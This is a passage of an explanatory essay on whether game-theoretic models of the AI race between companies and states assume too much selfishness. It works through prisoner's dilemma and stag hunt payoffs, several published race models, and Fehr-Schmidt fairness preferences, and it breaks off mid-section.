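# Do models of the AI race assume more selfishness than people show?

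## What is the race-to-the-bottom argument, and what would make an actor selfish?

In a race to the bottom, each competitor reduces its safety effort because its rivals do, or might. In artificial intelligence, the competitors are the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the governments that support them, chiefly those of the United States and China. Safety effort is the work that makes a system less likely to do harm: testing it before release, guarding it against misuse, and delaying or dropping it if the tests go badly. The fear is that competition will lead them to cut this work even though they would all rather keep it.

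Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put the argument in mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and economists are still working on it. UChicago News reported in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may each prefer a slower, safer race, but none of them can easily slow down alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave the fullest statement of the argument without mathematics in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). It is less clear whether the argument needs anybody to be selfish, partly because people use the word to mean several different things.

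### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Being first is valuable. (Payoffs)
2. Safety work costs speed. (Payoffs)
3. Each developer chooses for itself, by its own goals, with no agreement that binds the others. (Motives, and partly payoffs)
4. Each developer expects its rivals to cut safety, or cannot rule it out. (Beliefs about rivals)
5. Therefore each developer cuts safety, and all end up worse off than if none had.

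People who make the argument often don't state the belief about rivals. "Chooses for itself" also combines two ideas, that no agreement binds the developer and that it acts on its own goals. The first is about payoffs, because a binding agreement would change what a developer gains by cutting corners. Only the second involves motives, and the premise doesn't specify the goals, which could be profit, prestige or a cure for cancer.

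In Askell and colleagues' account, a company that moves resources from safety to development improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the companies then hold much the same relative positions as before, but with less safety. Askell and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme, companies keep cutting safety until winning is barely worth it to the winner.

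A company's advantage from being first is uncertain. An early company can gain patents or trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. But latecomers can use the leader's research for free, see what the market wants and wait for regulators to decide on rules, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh the leader's. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be true of AI and present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads to premature release, but that firms may also wait and let their rivals experiment.

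The supposed prize is much larger for governments. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking) would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. They doubt this because a rival could steal the model or sabotage the project, and because a small lead may not be enough.

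Safety takes money and time for better data, testing and research into social effects. It can also make the product less appealing, as when a self-driving car has a speed cap. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, objects that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which make a model behave as its makers intend. That seems partly right, since a model that ignores instructions is a poor product. But the premise can still hold, because Askell and colleagues assume only that the next dollar spent on safety speeds up development less than the same dollar spent elsewhere. A company that had already done all the safety work that helps sales would still have to decide whether to spend money on the remaining safety work or on faster development.

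Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and wary customers penalize them for their failures. All three pressures looked weaker for AI in 2019. Buyers could not inspect a neural network, many harms fell on people who had bought nothing, and companies could move abroad to escape a strict regulator. Governments and courts can change these conditions, which is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loss of safety as a possible but not invariable result of competition.

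Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out in an online discussion that a race can start without harm to outsiders, though such harm makes it worse. Someone closely matched with a rival can rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up, much as people waste money in an auction where every bidder pays, win or lose.

### Two games

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that stands for how much a player values an outcome. Each cell in the tables below lists developer A's payoff first and developer B's second.

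The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. Here it is with safety in place of silence:

| | B keeps up safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps up safety | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts safety | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps up safety, A gets 5 by cutting it and 3 by not cutting it. If B cuts safety, A gets 1 by cutting it too and 0 by not cutting it. Cutting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a player more whatever the other player does. The same holds for B, so both cut and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Mutual cutting is also the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Mutual safety is not an equilibrium because either developer could go from 3 to 5 by cutting.

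A developer could trust its rival completely and still cut safety, because the argument doesn't depend on beliefs about the rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the reasoning requires each player to know only its own payoffs.

Now lower a single number. Suppose that cutting safety while the rival keeps it up brings 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers shun the riskier product or a regulator fines its maker. The result is a stag hunt, after a fable of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

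| | B keeps up safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps up safety | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts safety | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, mutual safety and mutual cutting, and both players prefer mutual safety. A's better choice depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B keeping up safety. Keeping up safety gives A an average payoff of 3*p*, and cutting gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so safety is better when *p* is above one half. (In the prisoner's dilemma the two payoffs are 3*p* and 4*p* + 1, so cutting is better whatever *p* is.) The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, so hunting stag is better only if a hunter is more than 75% sure that the partner will do the same.

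Economists call this an assurance problem, where cooperation fails because actors doubt each other, not because they want to exploit each other. Askell and colleagues also separate these two causes. Of the five conditions they think favour cooperation, one is trust and the other four are the payoffs in the four cells. They add that trust and payoffs affect each other, since a developer has more reason to trust a rival that stands to gain from cooperating.

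A prisoner's dilemma can move towards a stag hunt without any change in what the players care about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma between two powers, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Keeping the powers' motives the same, they then lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3, because victory may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but on those numbers it still never does worse than restraint and does better if the rival races. The value of racing alone would have to fall below 3 to give a true stag hunt.

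Whether cutting safety in the first table is evidence of selfishness also depends on what the payoffs include. If they include everything a developer cares about, including other people's lives, then it is not evidence of selfishness, because altruists with different causes could face the same dilemma. If the payoffs include only money, as in most experiments, then the table leaves out part of what matters to a player who cares about more than money. For example, if someone would feel worse by more than 2 points for exploiting a partner who cooperated, the 5 is worth less than 3 to them, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Someone who valued each of the partner's points at more than two-thirds of one of their own would cooperate whatever the partner did.

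### Four things that "selfish" can mean

The strict meaning is a self-regarding preference: caring only about one's own payoff. Consider a company that sells courts a tool for judging how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. If the tool is biased, the accused suffer and the buyers mostly don't. A self-regarding seller fixes the bias only if fixing it pays. An other-regarding seller gives some weight to the accused as well. (Other-regarding is not a synonym for nice. A developer that would pay to see a rival fail is other-regarding too, out of spite.)

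Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains how the economist Amartya Sen divided the strict meaning of selfishness into three parts: a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption, their only goal is their own welfare, and their choices follow only their own goals. Someone can be selfish in one of these ways and not in the others. The head of an AI company who delays a release because an accident would make them miserable shows what Sen calls sympathy. One who would be happier breaking a promise to delay, but keeps it because breaking it would be wrong, shows what he calls commitment.

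Game theorists often use "self-interested" to mean something much weaker than selfish. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham tell students in their course slides, *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, that such an agent need not care only about itself. It has its own ranking of how the world might be, and acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a common view on which utility is whatever an agent consistently acts to bring about, whether the agent is a person, a bee, a firm or a country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. A person who sincerely wants that, and pursues it consistently, may race as hard as someone seeking profit.

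No observation could count against the thin meaning. If a company gave its profits away, we would just say it wanted to give them away. Sen complained about this in 1977, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He said economists had made a single ranking stand for a person's interests, welfare, sense of duty and actual choices, and asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?"

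Distrust can look like selfishness. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described how two people who fear each other may each decide to strike first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that neither has to be immoral. Each only has to think that the other might cheat. Similarly, an army of brave soldiers can run away if each expects the rest to run. A safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI, quoted in Lawfare, described the same problem in AI: even if a lab truly wants to develop AGI responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up."

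Finally, an actor may be motivated by duty to its own side. Company directors answer to shareholders and officials answer to citizens, and either may put that group first without gaining personally. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". An official who acts on that statement could be sacrificing a great deal for fellow citizens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's interest from the claim that it is morally right, which would require that the nation's victory be much better for the world as a whole.

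Askell and colleagues often treat companies as though they sought only profit, but they call this a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible, since the people who run, fund and staff companies care about what their products do. They also warn that treating companies as profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly worry that a country that races may convince its rival that it must race too.

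### The public goods game

Experimenters often study cooperation with a version of the prisoner's dilemma for groups, the public goods game. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a typical set of rules. Four players receive 20 tokens each, which are worth real money. Without knowing who the others are, and all at the same time, they decide how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a group project. For every token in the project, each of the four players earns 0.4 tokens, including any player who put in nothing. So a player ends the round with

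20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions.

Giving up a token costs the giver 1 and returns 0.4, a loss of 0.6. But the group as a whole gets back 1.6. The table gives one player's earnings when the other three all do the same thing:

| | Player keeps all 20 | Player contributes all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Other three keep everything | 20 | 8 |
| Other three contribute everything | 44 | 32 |

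Keeping everything earns the player 12 more tokens in either row, so it is the dominant strategy in money terms. If all four players keep everything, each finishes with the 20 tokens they started with. If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. A free rider keeps their tokens and still shares in the project. A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more or seem likely to.

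Contributing a token to the shared project in a public goods game resembles doing safety work that benefits everyone, such as research that makes all AI systems easier to control. The comparison is imperfect because a public goods game has no winner, while a developer in a race risks losing the prize on top of what it spends on the work.

### What would count as evidence

Theory predicts that players who care only about their own money will contribute nothing in a game played once. Contributions are therefore evidence against strict self-interest, but only if other explanations can be ruled out. Players may have misunderstood the rules, and even selfish players may have reason to cooperate early on if they will meet the same partners again, since this builds trust and avoids retaliation. The clearest evidence would come from people who give anonymously to partners they meet only once, even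 though they understand that they would earn more by keeping their money. Experimenters also have to ask what players expect of each other, because a conditional cooperator who distrusts the other players will behave just like a free rider.

Cooperation in a stag hunt is much weaker evidence of unselfishness, because a purely selfish player who trusted the other would also cooperate. Similarly, a selfish company could spend money on safety because its customers demanded it. A real race wouldn't show that the developers in it are selfish either, since decent developers might race out of fear.

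Evidence about how selfish people are would still not be enough to judge the models. The models assume too much selfishness only if their result depends on it, that is, if the race would slow when the developers in the model care about others as much as people actually do. If distrust or the size of the prize keeps the race going at the same pace, the mistake about motives doesn't change the result. People's concern for others would also have to persist when there is a prize for coming first, and when the person deciding is an executive or official who may see generosity that harms shareholders or citizens as a breach of duty.

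## What do the main models assume about the racers?

In nearly every formal model of the AI race, a racer chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. This is self-interest only in a thin sense, because the payoff can reflect any goal. Whether a model needs selfish racers depends partly on what its payoffs include, who suffers if an unsafe system fails, and what the racers can do about each other's behaviour.

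### A race between teams

Armstrong and colleagues wrote their model in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016, and several later modellers extended it or argued with it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team draws a capability *c* at random, with every value from 0 to μ (the Greek letter mu) equally likely.
2. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety.
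3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
4. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

Enmity, *e*, is how much a team loses if a rival builds a successful AI instead. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

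Full safety lowers a team's score by one point. So if μ is below 1, a careless team with no talent outscores a fully careful team with the most talent. If μ is large, talent matters more than carelessness.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is less odd than it sounds, because AI researchers know what money and knowledge they have but not how hard the problem is. The teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

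- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because either AI works with probability *s*. The difference is *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ.
- With probability 1/*n* the team was going to win anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team loses ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, that is, when *se*/μ = 1/*n*. This gives

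*s* = μ/(*en*) if μ is less than *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

Suppose five teams race with μ = 1 and enmity (*e*) = 1. If all start at full safety, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.002. As all the teams make such cuts, winning becomes worth less because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The teams stop when safety reaches 0.2, where a further cut of 0.01 would gain 0.002, no more than it loses. The risk of disaster is then 80%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, safety settles at 0.4 and the risk is 60%. At an enmity of 0.2, the teams keep full safety and there is no risk.

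All the racers are worse off when they all cut safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the same model to companies, gives a formula for each company's expected payoff. For five companies with an enmity of 1, that payoff is 0.04. If all five had kept full safety, each would still have had a one-in-five chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.2.

The race becomes more dangerous when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team has little reason to be careful, since its carelessness only matters if it wins, which it probably won't. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/2. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1, so its safety averages 1/3. The risk of disaster is therefore 2/3, up from 1/2 when teams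 don't know their own capability.

If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on Δ, the capability gap between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stays back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. A leader any more careful than that would be overtaken, so one only slightly ahead of a bitter rival takes almost no care.

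These are the risks of disaster that the formulas give when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

Low enmity therefore gives less protection when teams know their own capability. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 take no risk if they know nothing about capabilities, but the risk is 54% once each team knows its own.

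Nobody in this model misjudges a rival's intentions. In a Nash equilibrium each team expects the others to follow the strategies they do follow, so mistaken distrust can't be the cause of the race. Nor do the teams shrug off disaster, which no team prefers to a rival's success. (Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer it, with an enmity above 1, but leave them out.)

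### What enmity measures

Armstrong and colleagues set the value of success at 1 and the value of disaster at 0 for convenience. On any other scale,

*e* = (own success − rival's success) / (own success − disaster),

where each term is the value that the team puts on that outcome. If a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 60 and a disaster at 0, its enmity is 0.4. Suppose it then learns that a disaster would be far worse than it had thought, and values it at −100. Its enmity falls to 0.2, though it likes its rival no better than before.

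Enmity is different from selfishness. A company that cares only about its own profits would have an enmity of 0 if it shared fully in a rival's success, perhaps because the two own equal stakes in each other. Someone who would die for other people, but who believes that a rival government would use powerful AI to enslave them, would have an enmity close to 1. If both were in the race, the altruist would cut safety and the company would not.

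Selfish racers can have low enmity for other reasons too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* suggests that a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster out of self-interest alone, because coming first isn't worth very much or because a disaster would wreck the wider economy the company depends on.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the number for enmity, *e*, combines beliefs, payoffs and motives. Of the remedies they propose, building trust between groups changes beliefs about rivals, merging into a joint project changes the payoffs, and agreeing on common aims changes motives. All three lower *e*, so nobody could tell from its value alone whether a team was greedy, frightened or badly placed.

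### Developers that copy whoever earns more

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. The developers in its model copy each other rather than calculate an equilibrium.

In Han and colleagues' model, two developers race through *W* rounds of work towards a large prize, *B*. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which costs a small amount and gives a speed of 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and gives a higher speed, *s*. An unsafe developer finishes in *W*/*s* rounds and takes the whole prize from a safe rival, while developers who finish together split it. Developers also earn a small income each round, which an unsafe developer may lose if it is caught. The danger falls on the unsafe developer itself, which loses everything it has earned with probability *p* if it never plays SAFE.

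In a short race, the prize is so large that the other costs and incomes hardly matter. Payoffs here are measured in units of half the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60% chance of losing everything, two unsafe developers each earn 1.5 per round because they split the prize sooner, but they keep it only 40% of the time, so they average 0.6. An unsafe developer with a safe rival gets the whole prize, or 3 per round, and keeps 1.2 on average.

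| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 1, 1 | 0, 1.2 |
| A is unsafe | 1.2, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of losing everything rises to 70%, the payoffs of 1.2 and 0.6 fall to 0.9 and 0.45, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A developer then does better by choosing safety if it is at least 82% sure its rival will too.

Han and colleagues put 100 virtual developers in a population. From time to time one of them compares its average earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

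1 / (1 + exp(−β × (the other's earnings − its own))),

where β sets how strongly earnings matter. At β = 0.1, the value in most of their examples, a developer copies someone who earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, someone who earns the same with 50%, and someone who earns 10 less with 27%. Occasionally a developer tries another strategy at random.

Self-interest enters through this rule. The virtual developers have no motives, but a strategy spreads only through what it earns for its own user, and raising a rival's earnings doesn't help it spread. A population that copies in this way behaves much as if it were self-interested, even though Han and colleagues never assumed that the developers were. The rule seems to be a fair description of a market where firms imitate their most profitable competitor, but a poorer one of a few founders with strong convictions about what AI is for.

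In a short race, safe strategies are more likely to take over if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. But the developers would earn more if all were safe than if all were unsafe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 at the same speed. Han and colleagues call the range between these two values the dilemma zone, where copying leads to a result that is worse for everybody. With the payoffs above, the game in this zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 0.67. From there to 0.78 it is a stag hunt, so the developers have an assurance problem and copying leads them to the worse of two equilibria.

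When the risk of disaster is below 0.33, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development is better for social welfare, and they warn against regulating it. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to people outside the race. They also worked out a version where the racers share the losses from a disaster. It has the same thresholds for short races, but it leaves out harm to outsiders too.

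Some of the developers can reciprocate. They play SAFE in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. This strategy is known for sustaining cooperation in repeated games, but in a short race it does no better against unsafe developers than always playing SAFE, because one safe round is enough to fall behind and lose the prize. In a long race, where steady income matters more than a distant prize, both strategies do well unless the risk is small.

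The result also depends on who copies whom. Han and colleagues let any developer meet any other, while *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the developers in networks. A regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, changed almost nothing. Unsafe behaviour became much rarer in networks where a few developers had far more connections than the rest, even though the payoffs and the copying rule stayed the same.

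### Racing at a loss

A firm may race even if it expects building the technology to leave it worse off. In the working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (May 2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety makes "doom" less likely but delays the firm's arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

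In this model, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firm that does it only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected payoff is negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

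As an invented example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while doom is worth −20 to every firm. If the chance of doom is 25%, building AGI is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. If more firms then enter and all of them hurry, raising the chance to 40%, building AGI is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. But if a rival builds it with the same chance of doom, the firm expects −8. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it races because −2 is better than −8.

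More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the critical size. In a market with few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of the money on safety, while above the critical size they make it less safe.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, takes the same thought further. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI or let the other do it. *V* is the value of a working AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, and π the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

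leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large the catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe does affect whether the leader expects to gain from deploying, which requires *V* to be above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

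Let *I* be 8 and π be 0.8. A player then deploys once AGI is worth more than 10. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when AGI is worth more than 35, so the suicide region runs from 10 to 35. If the loss is 1,000, the region runs from 10 to 260. Players still deploy above 10 when the catastrophe is worse, so the range in which they act against their own interests widens.

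Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid the war, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger its reason to refrain. In the AGI race, refraining brings no such safety because the other player goes ahead.

Tan's argument depends mostly on that last assumption. The follower takes it for granted that the leader will deploy at that same moment, with the same chance of catastrophe. If holding back made the other player more likely to hold back too, or gave both of them time to make the system safer, the risk of catastrophe would no longer cancel out when the follower compares its options. In a 2025 report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon study an earlier moment, when two states are still deciding whether to accelerate. By Tan's account, they find that mutual restraint can be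 stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race is already under way. So the two models give the players the same motives and differ mainly in what each side expects its rival to do.

Tan also considers players who think they are more careful than their rivals. Such a player has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals *D* times the difference between the player's own chance of success and the rival's. In the example above, if the player puts its rival's chance of safe deployment at 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the premium is 10. This exceeds the deployment cost of 8, so the player would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Because the premium grows with *D*, a greater fear of catastrophe makes this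 player deploy sooner.

A race can go badly even when the stakes are less extreme. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the contest for a prize, but they can also make a catastrophe for everyone more likely. That risk depends only on the loosest player's restrictions. A player that is stricter than some rival therefore gives up part of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its restrictions to match the loosest player's. In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, all of them are equally reckless.

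In Polborn's model, players can differ greatly in how much they value victory. He gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who heard in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set off the atmosphere or the ocean. Compton's first response was that even Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending mankind. In the model, a player with that attitude places no value on winning. But only the preferences of the player who values winning most determine which levels of recklessness can be an equilibrium, so if one player is eager to win, the others behave as that player does, even if they all share Compton's attitude. And if a small technical advantage is enough to decide the contest, players choose the loosest restrictions possible even when all of them value victory far less than they fear catastrophe.

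The modellers disagree about the effect of extra competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms mean more danger, and Han and colleagues find that the dilemma zone grows. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually add to the risk, but can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Polborn finds that two rivals are the worst case, because in a larger field a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins. Which finding is right for AI depends much more on how the contest works than on anyone's motives.

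Choi and colleagues find that firms become more likely to release prematurely as their technologies become more alike. The firms in their model seek profit whether they rush or wait.

### Races between states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapt the Armstrong model to two states building a dangerous military technology. In their version, a higher score improves a state's chances of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and the size of the improvement depends on what they call decisiveness. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10, and more than 99% when it is 50. In the limit where decisiveness is infinite, the highest score always wins, as in the original model.

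This changes the results a good deal. When luck plays a large part, states gain little by cutting safety, so they are reluctant to do it even if their enmity is high. Public knowledge of capabilities isn't always harmful. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, it makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge does only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

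The missile race of the 1950s shows how a false belief about a rival can drive a race. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. By the time American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is weaker evidence about safety, because it concerns the number of missiles the Americans built rather than the care they took in building them.

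Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity between states can be high. First, the states may already be rivals. The researchers presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Second, the technology may be so powerful that losing the race threatens a state's security. Even bitter rivals don't take great risks to be first with a new fighter jet, because coming second does them little harm.

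Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that the losing state's tests can cause a disaster. Each state's precautions then partly protect its rival, so each state takes fewer precautions, much as players in a public goods game keep tokens for themselves. In another version, some states care less than others about a disaster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that these are more likely to be autocracies. A democracy in this version cuts safety more when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy, even though its own values are the same.

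*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the race. Two states gain knowledge of a technology at random intervals, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Since *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

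A state that is slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. If enmity is high and the trailing state's technology gives it a real chance of winning, it deploys early and recklessly. If enmity is moderate, or the state has little chance even if it cuts corners, it waits.

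Making a technology safer can also backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of this causing a disaster is below about 17%. At slightly higher risks there is an equilibrium where the laggard waits, and above about 20% there is one where the leader waits too. So lowering the risk from 21% to 16% could make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would stop waiting.

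Stafford and colleagues only consider strategies that depend on how much each state knows now, which is common in models of arms races. This means a state can't respond to its rival's record, such as by rewarding it for having waited last year or punishing it for having broken a promise. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), does allow for a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing without a world government, but only under some conditions.

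### Payoffs, disasters and responses to rivals

Most of these modellers leave out the ways people usually keep each other cooperating. When they do discuss fines, monitoring or a shared prize, someone outside the race generally has to supply them.

| Model | Whose payoff counts | Who bears the disaster | Can racers reciprocate, punish or make agreements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team's own, which can reflect any goal | All teams equally | No. Each team chooses once. |
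| Han and colleagues | Each developer's own earnings, which decide who copies whom | The unsafe developer, or all racers in another version | Some reciprocate by repeating a rival's last move. There is a fixed chance of being found out, but no agreements. |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Each firm's own | All firms, whether they race or not | There is no punishment between firms. A firm that can credibly commit to caution may slow its rivals. |
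| Tan | Each player's own, including its own loss in a catastrophe | Both players equally | No. Liability or a shared prize has to come from outside the game. |
| Polborn | Each player's own, with different values for winning | All players equally | No. In the main version all choose once, at the same time. |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each state's own | Both states equally | No. They leave agreements to future research. |
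| Stafford and colleagues | Each state's own | Both states, or only the one that deploys in another version | No. Strategies can't depend on past conduct. |
| Stafford and Trager | Each state's own | Many parties, while the benefits are private | Yes. A pact to share knowledge can enforce itself under some conditions. |

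## Is selfishness what drives the race in these models?

Selfishness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a race. Two developers who care only about humanity may race because each thinks the other is more likely to cause a disaster. Selfish developers may hold back because they expect to deal with each other again or because they want to survive. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is a convenient starting point because it is easy to change the players' motives while keeping everything else the same.

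### Fairness and altruism

Suppose that the payoffs in that game are money and that the developers also care how their earnings compare. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wrote such a player's utility as

own payoff − α × (how far the player is behind) − β × (how far the player is ahead).

Fehr and Schmidt call this inequity aversion. Alpha (α) measures how much a player minds having less than the other, and beta (β) measures how much the player minds having more. They assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also keep β below 1, because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar.

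If only one developer cuts safety, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Being 5 points ahead reduces the value of this outcome to 5 − 5β for the developer that cut safety, and being 5 points behind reduces it to −5α for the rival.

| | B keeps up safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps up safety | 3, 3 | −5α, 5 − 5β |
| A cuts safety | 5 − 5β, −5α | 1, 1 |

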